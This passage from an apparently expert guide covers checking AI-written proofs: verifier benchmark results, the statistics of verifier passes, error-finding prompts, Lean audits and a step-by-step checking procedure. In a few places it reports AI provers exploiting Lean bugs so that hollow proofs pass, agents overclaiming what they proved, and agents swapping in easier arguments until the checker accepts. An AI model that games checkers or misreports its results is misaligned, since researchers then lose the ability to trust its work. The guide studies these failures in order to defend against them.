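| Putnam100 (58, 50) | gpt-5-mini | 0% | 58.1% | 82.9% |
| Hard2Verify (163, 37) | gpt-oss-120b | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% |
| Hard2Verify (163, 37) | gpt-5-mini | 66.3% | 82.9% | 85.7% |
| FirstProof-Eval (59, 35) | gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% |
| FirstProof-Eval (59, 35) | gpt-5-mini | 0% | 42.6% | 60.0% |

Where the single judge scored zero, it had rejected more than the allowed 5 percent of correct proofs, so the only rule that met the limit was to accept every proof. On FirstProof-Eval with gpt-oss-120b, voting accepted about 38 of the 59 wrong proofs and OSVerify accepted about 25. Training the validator on examples of real and false objections raised the share of wrong proofs that OSVerify caught to 62.3 percent on FirstProof-Eval and 89.6 percent on Putnam100, but did not raise it on Hard2Verify.

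Nie and colleagues chose weak models on purpose, to imitate problems that are too hard for the verifier. Stronger models may do better, but the paper gives no such rates for them.

The 5 percent limit is also imprecise. FirstProof-Eval has only 35 correct proofs, so the limit allows at most one wrong rejection, and a method that wrongly rejects one in 35 could have a true error rate of up to about 15 percent on correct proofs. The thresholds in the table were also chosen using the same proofs that the methods were tested on, which makes both voting and OSVerify look better. When Nie and colleagues set the threshold on 100 other correct Putnam proofs, OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b still rejected 45 of the 58 wrong proofs and only two of the 50 correct ones, while voting rejected none. They report no such test for research proofs.

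For someone who wants to build on a proof, the definition of an error matters more. On FirstProof-Eval, a proof could pass with its hardest step only sketched. The instructions allowed expert-level sketches, and a gap counted as minor if the proof stated the needed claim and gave a coherent route to it, even if a reader could not easily fill in the details.

### Research papers

The Manin constant is a whole number that compares two natural ways of scaling an object attached to an elliptic curve. More than 50 years ago, Yuri Manin conjectured that it is always 1 or −1 for a suitably chosen curve. *On the Manin Constant* (Chi, Liu and Nie, 2026) proves the conjecture with an argument that came mostly from AI.

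Chi ran 12 separate checks of a draft with GPT-6 Astra in Codex and with Claude Opus 5.5, and none found a mistake. Shurui Liu then ran OSVerify on GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model. That run found a false claim in the draft, that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the p-adic numbers, and suggested repairs for the three places the claim affected. A later run with GPT-6 Astra found no further mistakes.

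An older model succeeded where newer ones had failed, which suggests the method helped. But none of the 12 checks had used GPT-5.6 Sol, and Chi and colleagues don't report asking it for an ordinary review, so it might have found the error without OSVerify.

Liu describes a similar case, an AI-assisted manuscript by Q. Tang showing that two bases from representation theory are the same. GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and Codex reviewed it, but OSVerify then caught a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found no further errors. OSVerify then caught another error that broke the proof.

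OSVerify also found mistakes in all eleven of the OpenAI preprints it was tried on, on subjects such as the Kakeya problem in four dimensions. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own models had overlooked. The main conclusions still held after revision, so a confirmed mistake is a reason to repair a proof but not necessarily to give up the theorem.

Published human work also contains many mistakes, which makes finding them in all eleven preprints less surprising. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or table entries, in published AI research. It found an average of 5.9 per paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. Experts reviewed 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, so about one in six of those reviewed was a false alarm. Nie and colleagues don't give a false-alarm count for the eleven preprints.

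The people who report these successes are not independent of the tool. Shurui Liu co-authored both the OSVerify paper and the Manin paper, ran OSVerify on the Manin draft, and wrote the notes that recommend the tool. James Zou worked on both OSVerify and *To Err Is Human*. Another expert can check whether a particular error is real, so this overlap matters more for the choice of cases, because a team has less reason to write up the drafts in which its tool missed an error.

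Castillo-Ramirez (2026), who had no part in OSVerify, reports something similar on a smaller scale. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, and all five flags were right. Some were counterexamples to stated theorems. In one of Castillo-Ramirez's own papers, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol found the same flaw in a proof that a co-author had noticed months earlier, and added that the theorem still seemed to hold. Nobody knows how many mistakes the AI missed in the other papers. Castillo-Ramirez points out that a reader can check a specific objection in a few minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

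### Seventeen out of seventeen

QED's verifier works in two stages. In the first, it compares the proof's statement with the original word by word, then checks that the proof is complete, that the cited theorems exist and apply, and that the parts of the argument fit together. A proof that passes goes to another agent, which goes through it line by line and marks each assertion as pass, fail or uncertain.

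An and colleagues looked at 214 drafts that GPT-5.5 had both written and checked. The verifier accepted 17, and experts upheld all of them. Early experience with same-model checking suggested a worse result, so separating writing from checking probably compensates for some of the shared blind spots.

Seventeen successes still leave room for a substantial error rate. If a share p of accepted proofs were wrong, the chance that 17 independent ones would all be correct is

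(1 − p)^17.

For p = 0.16, this is about 5 percent, so at 95 percent confidence the result rules out only error rates above about 16 percent.

Even that is optimistic, because the 17 proofs are not independent. The run records list twelve problems within the project on fluid equations, so most of the accepted proofs may come from that one project and would share definitions, techniques and an expert reviewer. Four of the five solved projects used OpenAI's models, so if the proofs in each project were either all right or all wrong, the 17 would count as about four independent results. The same calculation would then allow an error rate of up to 53 percent. The right upper limit is probably between these two.

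Experts did not systematically review the 197 rejected drafts, so the verifier's false negative rate, the share of correct proofs it rejects, is unknown. It may have rejected only wrong proofs, or it may have been so strict that a researcher who relied on it would have thrown away many correct ones. A verifier that rejects almost everything can easily have a perfect record on the few proofs it accepts.

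### What a pass is worth

Suppose a researcher thinks a proof is as likely to be right as wrong, and a verifier accepts it. The verifier rejects 5 percent of correct proofs and 58 percent of wrong ones, as OSVerify with gpt-oss-120b does on FirstProof-Eval. Out of 100 correct proofs and 100 wrong ones, it would pass 95 correct and 42 wrong. A proof that passes is therefore correct with probability 95/137, or about 69 percent.

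With a true negative rate of 90 percent, only 10 wrong proofs would pass, and the probability that a passing proof is correct would be 95/105, or about 90 percent. OSVerify reached about that true negative rate only on competition problems, and only with a trained validator or with another verifier proposing the errors.

The result also depends on how plausible the proof was before the check. The 36 percent column in the next table is close to the rate for voting with 16 votes on FirstProof-Eval.

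| Probability before the check | After a pass, true negative rate 36% | 58% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 36% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 90% |
| 80% | 86% | 90% | 97% |

If an agent produces a proof of a claim that specialists failed to prove for years, the first row may be the right one to use. Even if the middle verifier passed it, the proof would then be more likely wrong than right.

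A rejection is stronger evidence than an acceptance. The same verifier would reject 5 of the 100 correct proofs and 58 of the 100 wrong ones, so if a proof was equally likely to be correct or wrong before the check, a rejection lowers its chance of being correct to 8 percent. A rejection should also come with a specific objection, which the researcher can check without relying on these rates.

### Why repeated passes add little

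When the 58 percent verifier passes a proof, the odds that the proof is correct rise by a factor of 95/42, or about 2.3. If each further pass had the same effect, two passes would raise a 50 percent chance to 84 percent, and twelve would raise it to odds of about 18,000 to 1. But the Manin draft passed 12 checks with a false claim in it.

Multiplying is valid only if the checks make their mistakes independently, and checks by the same model don't. Suppose that 40 of the 100 wrong proofs contain an error that the model cannot recognise, and that it misses the errors in only one in 30 of the other 60. The first check then passes 42 wrong proofs. A second check removes two of these but passes the other 40 again. If the same 95 correct proofs pass both times, the probability that a proof that passes is correct rises only from 69 to 70 percent.

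The gains from voting level off in the same way, because extra votes give a more precise estimate of how often the model rejects a proof without raising that rate. With gpt-oss-120b, going from 16 to 64 votes left the true negative rate at 35.6 percent on FirstProof-Eval and lowered it from 41.4 to 39.7 percent on Putnam100.

On FirstProof-Eval, rejecting a proof if any of 16 runs raised an objection ruled out more than 10 percent of the correct proofs with either model. Extra runs are more useful as a source of objections for a person to check. A second check adds more if it differs from the first, for example by using another company's model or looking only at the citations.

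Many agents revise a proof until a verifier accepts it, and each wrong draft is another chance for the verifier to miss an error. If each wrong draft had an independent 42 percent chance of passing, at least one of three wrong drafts would pass about 80 percent of the time. It is therefore worth asking the agent how many drafts the verifier rejected before accepting one.

### Wording the request

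Asking a model "Is this proof correct?" encourages it to say yes. OSVerify instead prompts its proposer to act as an error finder and to return an empty list if the proof is correct. A researcher can write a similar prompt by hand, and should send it in a fresh session with only the statement, the definitions and the proof. How readily a model gives praise can differ between users, as it did for Conitzer and O'Donnell, so it is safer not to mention who wrote the proof or that it has passed other checks.

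A first request might read:

> Find the errors in the proof below. First write down exactly what it proves, and list every difference from the stated theorem, including changes to quantifiers, hypotheses and definitions. Then, for each step that is false or lacks a necessary reason, quote the passage, explain why it fails, and say which later steps depend on it. Give a counterexample if you can. Mark steps you cannot confirm as uncertain. If you find no errors, say so and do not invent any.

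The comparison with the theorem comes first because a correct argument may prove less than the theorem. In the Manin project, agents at first claimed to have proved the conjecture when they had shown only that the constant divides the degree of a certain map.

It also helps to list common kinds of errors for the checker. OSVerify's instructions include unjustified appeals to symmetry, inductions without a valid base case, missing cases, theorems used without checking their hypotheses, and estimates that skip the crucial inequality. Checking citations needs a separate request. QED's verifier opens each source, finds the exact statement, compares it with the proof's wording and checks every condition. An and colleagues repeatedly found that a single agent given all these jobs missed serious errors.

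The request should also specify how strict the second AI should be. If the researcher plans to build on the proof, the AI should count any missing argument as an error unless a competent reader could easily supply it. Nie and colleagues used roughly this standard for Hard2Verify, but not for research proofs.

Each objection then goes to another fresh session, along with the full proof, and the model should try to find out whether the objection is wrong. It should restate the exact claim being disputed, look for a justification elsewhere in the proof, and confirm that any counterexample satisfies all the assumptions. For example, a counterexample at n = 0 doesn't refute a claim about positive whole numbers. If the model can't refute the objection, it should say whether the error breaks the proof or only needs a local repair. The researcher can then check the remaining objections personally,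 starting with any that come with a counterexample.

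## Checking a proof with a proof assistant

The 12 AI checks that missed the false claim in the Manin draft all depended on a model's judgment. A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof by fixed rules, which its kernel applies. Someone, today usually a coding agent, first has to translate the theorem and its proof into Lean's language. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is almost certainly true, but the researcher still has to check that it matches the intended theorem.

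### How Lean checks two lines

This is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem flip_and (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line states that for any propositions p and q, if "p ∧ q" is true, then "q ∧ p" is true (∧ means "and"). The letter h names the assumption that "p ∧ q" is true. In Lean, a proof of "p ∧ q" is a pair made up of a proof of p followed by a proof of q. So h.1 proves p, h.2 proves q, and the second line pairs them in the opposite order.

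The kernel works out what this new pair proves, which is q ∧ p, and compares it with the statement. They match, so it accepts the theorem. With ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, the pair would prove p ∧ q. A human reader would accept that because the order makes no difference, but Lean would reject it. The kernel checks a million-line proof the same way, by working out what each piece proves and checking that it is exactly what the next piece needs.

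People rarely write such pairs by hand. They use commands called tactics to build the proof of a step. For example, the tactic omega proves simple facts about whole numbers. A large program called the elaborator runs the tactics and turns the file into the explicit form that the kernel checks. In Rute's *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Niels Voss explains that the elaborator has bugs, but that the kernel should catch any wrong proof that results. The kernel's check is likewise the same whether a person or a language model wrote the file.

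An accepted proof shows that the formal statement follows from the definitions in the file and from the axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Someone still has to read the statement, the definitions and the list of axioms.

### Statements that don't mean what they seem to

Lean's conventions can change what a statement means without anyone intending it. In Mathlib, dividing any number by zero gives 0. The formula 2σ⁴/(n − 1) for the variance of s² therefore holds in Lean even for a sample of one. In that case s² is 0/0, which is 0, so its variance is 0, and the formula also gives 0. The kernel is correct to accept this case, even though s² has no meaning for a sample of one in ordinary statistics.

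Definitions that an agent writes for one project are riskier, because nobody has used them before. Suppose an agent defines a prime as a positive whole number with no divisors except 1 and itself. This wrongly includes 1, which is easy to miss. The agent could still prove that there are infinitely many primes without anyone noticing the mistake, but unique factorisation would fail, because 6 would be both 2 × 3 and 1 × 2 × 3.

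A theorem can also be true only because its hypotheses contradict each other. Lean accepts this one:

```
theorem strange (n : Nat) (h₁ : n < 5) (h₂ : 7 < n) : 0 = 1 :=
  by omega
```

No number is both less than 5 and greater than 7, so the theorem's conclusion, 0 = 1, applies only in a case that never occurs. Logicians call such a theorem vacuously true.

This contradiction is easy to see, but others can be harder to spot. For example, it is true that every graph with seven vertices and exactly three neighbours per vertex contains a triangle, and also true that none of them does, because no such graph exists. Adding up the neighbours of all the vertices counts every edge twice, so the total must be even, but here it would be 21.

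Similar mistakes occurred in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, a public collection of formal versions of the seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. A review in September 2026 found that the geometric objects in its version of the Hodge conjecture had no complex points. One condition matched the points with an enormous set of maps, and another required the points to fit into a projective space. Both conditions can hold only if there are no points. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, contributed a Lean proof that the formal conjecture was vacuously true. In the file on Yang–Mills theory, one requirement in the definition was contradictory, so no theory could satisfy it.

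The collection's version of P versus NP had a different fault. P contains the problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. Because of an error in how the file encoded solutions, every problem counted as in NP, including the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. No computer can solve the halting problem, so it is not in P. Anyone could have used it to "prove" that P and NP differ without making any progress on the real question.

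### The forced Navier–Stokes equations

In September 2026, mathematicians argued about a formal statement that contained no such mistake. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay problem asks whether a smooth flow can break down by reaching infinite speed. Proving any one of the four statements in its official description, A to D, solves the problem. According to A and B, a fluid with no outside force on it always flows smoothly. According to C and D, there is some smooth starting state and some smooth outside force for which the flow does not stay smooth.

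OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D on September 8, with a formal version in Lean. The description of the code in OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler* also makes the force explicit: in whole space, for every positive viscosity, there are smooth initial data and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy exists for all time.

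Critics object that most specialists wanted to know what happens without a force. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* (Howlett, 2026), the mathematician Luis Silvestre says that the Clay problem is settled but the most important problem remains open. On September 17, three mathematicians posted a proof that the breakdown disappears when the force is removed, so OpenAI's method cannot settle the unforced case.

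On the other side, Diego Córdoba, whose work with Luis Martínez-Zoroa prepared the way for the result, told Howlett that some outside force acts on every known fluid. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the problem's official description, said in Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved". OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

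The two sides agree about the theorem, but Lean can't settle whether the forced or the unforced problem matters more. OpenAI proved option C, and the unforced problem was still open when Howlett reported on the dispute on September 21. Options A and C don't contradict each other, because a fluid's flow could always stay smooth without an external force and still break down under a carefully designed one.

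Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, distinguish the theorem in Lean from the theorem in the paper, and both from the achievement the announcement describes. Both theorems match the official option C. The disagreement is about whether "a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem" fairly describes that result.

A small change in wording could have made the formal statement worthless. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* once combined the official options into a single claim that at least one of them holds. If option A is false, some fluid breaks down with no force. Option C allows a smooth force, and a force of zero is smooth, so C is then true. "A or C" therefore holds however fluids behave, though the argument also needs a rescaling to adjust the viscosity. The maintainers removed the combined claim in June 2026, but it came back in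 July and they removed it again in September. They now keep a Lean proof, which uses no fluid dynamics, that the claim is trivial.

### Connes's rigidity conjecture

The dispute over OpenAI's disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture is about conditions in the statement. A group is a set with an operation such as addition, and every group has an algebra of operators built from it, called its group von Neumann algebra. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, the numbers 0 to 3 form a group under addition modulo 4, and the four pairs of numbers modulo 2 form another. In the first group, it takes four 1s to add up to 0, while in the second, adding any pair to itself gives zero. Yet both groups have the same algebra, which amounts to the functions on four points.

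Alain Connes conjectured in 1982 that the algebra determines the group if the group has two properties. The first, called ICC, requires every element g except the identity to have infinitely many conjugates, which are the elements hgh⁻¹ for h in the group. The second, property (T), strongly restricts how the group can act on a Hilbert space.

OpenAI's counterexample is chapter 4 of *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, which the company released on August 1, 2026. Its two infinite groups differ in the same way as the four-element groups. One has elements that reach the identity only after four steps and the other has none, yet their algebras are the same.

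Nielsen objected that month, questioning whether OpenAI's groups meet the conjecture's conditions. If they did not, the result would lose most of its interest, because counterexamples are easy to find without the ICC condition, as the four-element groups show. The formal version has no unfinished steps, so the kernel has confirmed the properties as the file defines them. Someone still has to read the definitions to check that they are the standard ones.

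Later evidence favours OpenAI. In *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, Zhou (2026) describes OpenAI's groups as having both properties and gives a different counterexample, found independently at about the same time. Sienicki and Sienicki reviewed 18 assessments of OpenAI's ten August results. Only one covers this chapter, and its verdict was that the construction is sound, with mainly notational problems.

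Zhou's example disproves the conjecture even if OpenAI's proof contains an error. Both disproofs involved AI, however, since Zhou worked with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Zhou used Lean for only selected parts of the argument. *Lean Pool* (2026), an archive of formal mathematics, lists a conditional version of Zhou's result, which assumes some facts instead of proving them.

OpenAI's theorem also gives infinitely many different groups with the same algebra, while Zhou's gives only two. According to MathWorld, this answers a question Sorin Popa asked in 2013. Zhou's result doesn't settle that question, so the answer still depends on OpenAI's own proof.

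Objections to a proof need checking too. An early audit in the Sienickis' project seemed to find a reversed condition in another of the ten chapters. The condition concerned the probability of failure, which the paper marks with a bar over a letter. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, leaving the symbol for the probability of success. The auditors withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page. A coding agent that reads a paper as a PDF can make the same mistake, so giving it the LaTeX source is safer.

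### Axioms, "sorry" and tricks in the code

Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. One treats two propositions as equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and the third is used to treat related objects as equal. An author can add more axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Adding one can be reasonable for a published theorem that would take months to formalize, but Rute warns that every added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust.

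In Lean, the keyword "sorry" stands in for a missing proof. Lean normally accepts it with a warning, so that users can sketch a long argument and fill in the steps later. An agent's file may therefore compile even though the hardest step is still a "sorry". The command "#print axioms", followed by the name of a theorem, lists every axiom the proof depends on. If the proof uses a "sorry", either directly or through another result, the list includes sorryAx.

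The warning doesn't always appear. In April 2025, Wang Jingting noticed that some of the proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model that writes Lean, did not prove anything. They relied on a bug in an older version of Lean that let a tactic fail and silently fill the step with "sorry". The list of axioms would have revealed the "sorry". Developers of such models worry about this kind of bug because training rewards a model for every proof that the checker accepts, including false ones.

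In September 2023, Jannis Limperg showed that even checking the list of axioms can miss an invalid proof. A Lean file may contain programs that run while Lean processes the file. Limperg used one to create a proof of False, the proposition that is never true, and "#print axioms" did not detect it. Every statement follows from False, just as 0 = 1 followed from the impossible hypotheses about n.

Some users asked for restrictions on such programs, but these seemed impractical. Sebastian Ullrich suggested having Lean check the compiled proof again without running any of the author's programs, and the tool lean4checker now does this. It also catches files that use a debugging option to skip the kernel.

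The kernel has had at least one serious bug. Mario Carneiro found it in May 2025 while developing lean4lean, a second checker, and the developers have since fixed it. Such a bug can let a false theorem through even if the author is honest, though an honest author is unlikely to trigger it. A separately written checker helps because a false proof would have to get past both programs.

Forum members disagree about how much these exploits matter. Violeta Hernández was disappointed that Lean could not guarantee a proof against someone determined to cheat. Rute replied in December 2025 that this had rarely been a problem so far, but still wanted better tools and advice. At the time, Rute considered Comparator, which compares a finished proof with a statement fixed beforehand, to be in beta at best. By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing instructions for checking its Navier–Stokes proof with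 Comparator. For a researcher whose own agent writes the proof, deliberate fraud is a smaller risk than an agent that has learned to make a checker accept its work.

### When the formal proof departs from the paper

A researcher often receives a written proof together with a formal one, and may assume that the kernel has checked both. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why that doesn't follow. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof that

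p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and claimed that both factors are nonnegative. At x = 0 the first factor is −1, and the product is −1 as well, although p(0) is 1. They asked for this argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The theorem was true and Lean accepted it, but the written proof was still wrong.

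This happens because the agent works until Lean accepts something. If the written argument fails, the easiest way to succeed is to find another one. The agent may also replace a correct argument if a different one is easier to formalize.

Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper with its Lean code and found that two estimates differ. One bounds the solution of an auxiliary equation. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of a given function F, while the closest theorem in Lean uses m + 5. The Lean version is weaker because it assumes more about F.

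The extra derivative comes from a difference in the proofs. Both write the solution as a sum of waves, one for each pair k of whole numbers. Taking m derivatives and solving the equation multiplies the size of wave k by about |k|^(m+1), and each controlled derivative of F divides it by about |k|. The terms therefore shrink like |k|^(−3) with m + 4 derivatives and like |k|^(−4) with m + 5. In two dimensions, the sum is finite whenever the power is below −2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The paper's estimate therefore holds if the earlier bound it uses is correct, and the mismatch does not indicate an error in the paper.

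The other estimate concerns the fluid's pressure. The paper bounds a quantity using only the size of a velocity, while the bound in the Lean proof also depends on how quickly that velocity changes from place to place. The two proofs use different inequalities, and Bastounis and colleagues find the results hard to compare.

They accept that the Lean code shows the main theorem to be correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI describes the code as formalizing "the results presented in" its papers, which need not include every intermediate estimate, so both positions can be right. Someone who needs only the main theorem can rely on the formal version. But using the paper's four-derivative estimate elsewhere requires checking it separately, because the Lean theorem that Bastounis and colleagues compared it with does not establish it.

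The paper also proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. No program can therefore translate every possible text faithfully, but a person can still compare one lemma with its formal version. After the researchers told ChatGPT which estimate worried them, it pointed out each of the two differences in just over three minutes, though confirming them by hand took much longer.

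Some authors say exactly what they have formalized. *Kaplansky's conjectures fail for torsion-free hyperbolic groups in positive characteristic* (2026) includes a table that matches its statements with the Lean theorems that prove them and notes where the form has changed. For example, one condition requires a degree of at least 7 in Lean but at least 5 in the paper. The paper also lists what has not been formalized, including the claim that some of its groups are not sofic (roughly, that finite permutations can't approximate them).

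A bare "yes" is much less useful. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of results from OpenAI's October release, lists a counterexample to one of Kaplansky's conjectures with "a non-sofic group as a consequence" and marks the entry "yes" for Lean. A reader can't tell whether the formal proof also covers the consequence.

### Cost and reliability

Formalizing a long proof used to take years. Anthropic reports that Claude produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard had been leading a community project to formalize the theorem since 2024. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but two months into the review, a reviewer found a serious gap that took a year to repair.

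Claude's proof has 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. Dozens of agents worked on it and produced about six billion output tokens (word fragments), or roughly 460 for each line of the final proof. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a map of the dependencies between theorems. The only human input to the mathematics was an occasional instruction about what to do next.

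The finished proof uses only the three standard axioms, and a comparison tool confirmed that its statement matches Mathlib's statement of the theorem. Buzzard, who reviewed it, called it an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" and considers the result robust enough for others to build on.

A researcher's lemma will usually take far less work to formalize than Fermat's theorem. Much of the work on that theorem went into background mathematics that nobody had yet formalized, so the work for a new lemma depends mostly on how much of its subject Mathlib already covers. GPT-6 Astra took 17 hours to formalize and verify the Navier–Stokes proof. In a smaller experiment with three personal Claude subscriptions, Anthropic's researchers took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem (every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes).

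Agents are less reliable at translating the statement into Lean. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this separately from proving in *Turing Agent*, using 143 problems from theoretical computer science. Their system reviews each statement for meaning before returning it. Nearly all of its statements compiled in Lean, but only about 57 to 62 percent were faithful to the original problem.

When Chen and colleagues supplied the formal statement, the system proved about 83 percent of 248 other theorems on its first attempt. The two sets of problems differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. A failed proof is easier to notice than a mistranslated statement, because Lean rejects the proof but gives no error message for the mistranslation.

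The figures come from GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and stronger models may translate better. About 13 percent of the machine-checked files in OpenAI's October release had a mismatch. Theoretical computer science is also hard to translate, because its statements often depend on the exact order of "for every" and "there is". Even so, a researcher who has not read the formal statement has little reason to assume it is the right one.

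### An audit for someone who doesn't write Lean

A person can audit a formal proof without knowing how to write one, because the proof assistant's kernel checks the steps. The audit covers the statement, the definitions, the axioms and the kernel's check.

The check begins with the main statement and every definition it relies on that doesn't come from Mathlib. An agent can collect these in one document, with a plain-language explanation next to each line. The researcher then compares them with the original lemma, checking what kind of object each letter stands for, which assumptions appear, what each "there is" may depend on, and what the conclusion claims. Turing Agent's reviewer checks much the same things. A new AI session that has not seen the original lemma can also translate the formal statement back into prose, which makes differences easier to notice.

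For example, Bean's theorem is that a Latin square with few enough filled cells has an even number of completions. Suppose an agent formalizes it, but defines a completion as having each symbol once in every row and leaves out the columns. The theorem is still true, but now it's easy to prove. A row with k empty cells has k × (k − 1) × … × 1 completions if its filled cells don't repeat a symbol, and none if they do. Either number is even when k is at least 2. With so few filled cells, some row always has at least two empty ones, so the total, which is the product of the row counts, is even. Lean would accept this proof, and the agent could still give the theorem Bean's title.

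A researcher who overlooks that the definition leaves out the columns can still catch the mistake by testing it on a known example. The 3 × 3 grid with a single 0 in the corner has four completions. The faulty definition gives 72, because it allows 2 choices for the first row and 6 for each of the others. The agent can have Lean calculate or prove the number.

At least one test should use an example that satisfies all the hypotheses, which rules out a vacuous theorem. Another should use something the definition ought to exclude, such as 1 for a definition of prime numbers. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4* similarly asks anyone who changes one of its statements to add a test showing that the new version is not trivial to prove or refute.

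The next step is to run "#print axioms" on the main theorem and read the list.

| Entry in the list | What it means |
|---|---|
| propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound | The three standard axioms |
| sorryAx | At least one step has no proof |
| Lean.ofReduceBool or Lean.trustCompiler | The proof trusts the output of a compiled program, which the kernel has not checked |
| Any other name | Someone added an assumption, which needs its own justification |

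A proof that trusts a compiled program can still be correct, but someone has to check each use by hand. Kim Morrison did this for Lean proofs of Olympiad problems that the company Harmonic published in 2025, and concluded that the uses were fine. An added assumption can also appear as a hypothesis in the statement instead of an axiom. It won't be in the list of axioms, so the researcher has to find it by reading the statement.

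Finally, the researcher rechecks the proof with a separate tool, on a fresh copy of the files and preferably on a computer that the agent hasn't used. One such tool, lean4checker, runs the compiled proof through the kernel again. Another, Comparator, also needs a challenge file, which contains the statement with "sorry" in place of the proof. If the researcher approves this file before the agent starts proving, Comparator will detect it if the agent later makes the theorem easier. A search for "sorry" across the whole project can give a false alarm, because the challenge file contains the word deliberately.

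Famous theorems often have a formal statement that many people have already examined, as Fermat's Last Theorem does in Mathlib, but a lemma from a new preprint does not. In Rute's discussion, Timothy Chow considers it very hard for an average referee to check that such a lemma matches its formal version. The researcher who needs the lemma is usually better placed to check this, and should personally write or approve the challenge file. Running a second kernel, as Akiyama did with nanoda, is also worthwhile for a result that much else will depend on.

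## A checking procedure, worked through on one lemma

Each way of checking a proof catches different errors, and some take much longer than others. A researcher with one AI-written lemma can save a lot of work by starting with quick, decisive checks, since a counterexample found in a minute can make a week of reading unnecessary.

| Step | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the statement you need, before reading the proof | You can't say exactly what you need |
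| 2 | Compare it word for word with the statement the proof establishes | They differ in a way that matters to you |
| 3 | Try to refute the claim | You find a counterexample and confirm it |
| 4 | Map which steps depend on which | A step that the conclusion needs has no reason |
| 5 | Open every cited theorem | The theorem isn't there, or a hypothesis fails |
| 6 | Rederive the hardest step without looking at the text | You can neither rederive it nor follow the written version |
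| 7 | Get an independent review | An objection breaks the proof |
| 8 | Formalize the proof, if the stakes warrant it | The formal statement isn't the one you need |
| 9 | Record who checked what, and how | |

A proof that fails a step goes back to the agent. After a repair, checking restarts at the earliest step the repair affects. If the agent closes a gap by adding an assumption, checking restarts at step 2, however small the change looks. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) describes a similar rule for a much larger proof. Mathematicians reviewed each formal statement separately from its proof. When they had to correct a statement that several tasks shared, the coordinator reopened every affected review and let the other work continue.

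Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, proposes a similar series of "gates" for economic theory. One model drafts the proof under strict rules, such as marking every gap. A second model tries to find flaws in the draft, a numerical check follows, and a final reviewer can reject the result. For a lemma that is easy to compute, it is better to run the numerical check before the second model's review, because a counterexample disproves the lemma. An AI's objection still needs someone to judge it, and Koren treats it only as a lead.

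Koren compared ways of using Claude Opus 4.8 on one open problem, how to design incentives that discourage students and instructors from manipulating grades. A single careful pass with no outside check produced the most polished document. In another run, Codex with GPT-5.5 tried to refute Claude's claims and overturned three of them. One of these was the claim that certain payments to instructors always add up to zero. With two instructors, that would require a certain quantity to be a sum of two functions, each depending on only one instructor's grades. Differentiating such a sum with respect to one instructor's grades and then the other's gives zero, but for this quantity the result is positive.

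In a third run, several agents worked under a reviewer, which rejected a scheme meant to reward honest grading. In a test case, always reporting the expected value scored −1.130, better than the −1.348 for an honest report. These runs show that outside checks can catch errors in a plausible draft, but not how often. Koren tried one problem, judged the objections alone, and warns that the mathematics in the paper is unverified.

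### The lemma and the session

The blog post *Maths with Claude* describes a lemma small enough to take through every step of the checking procedure. Its author had an old draft paper with a gap in a proof and worked on it with Claude Opus 4.5, partly in Claude Code.

The lemma starts with numbers in decreasing order, μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μₙ ≥ 0, and a positive number δ. For a set I of indices, let S(I) be δ plus the sum of the μ_i with i in I. Then φ(I) is the product, over all i in I, of the factors

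1 − μ_i / S(I).

According to the lemma, φ has the same smallest value over all sets of indices as over the initial sets {1}, {1, 2}, and so on up to {1, …, n}. This saves a great deal of computation, because for 30 numbers there are more than a billion sets of indices but only 30 initial sets.

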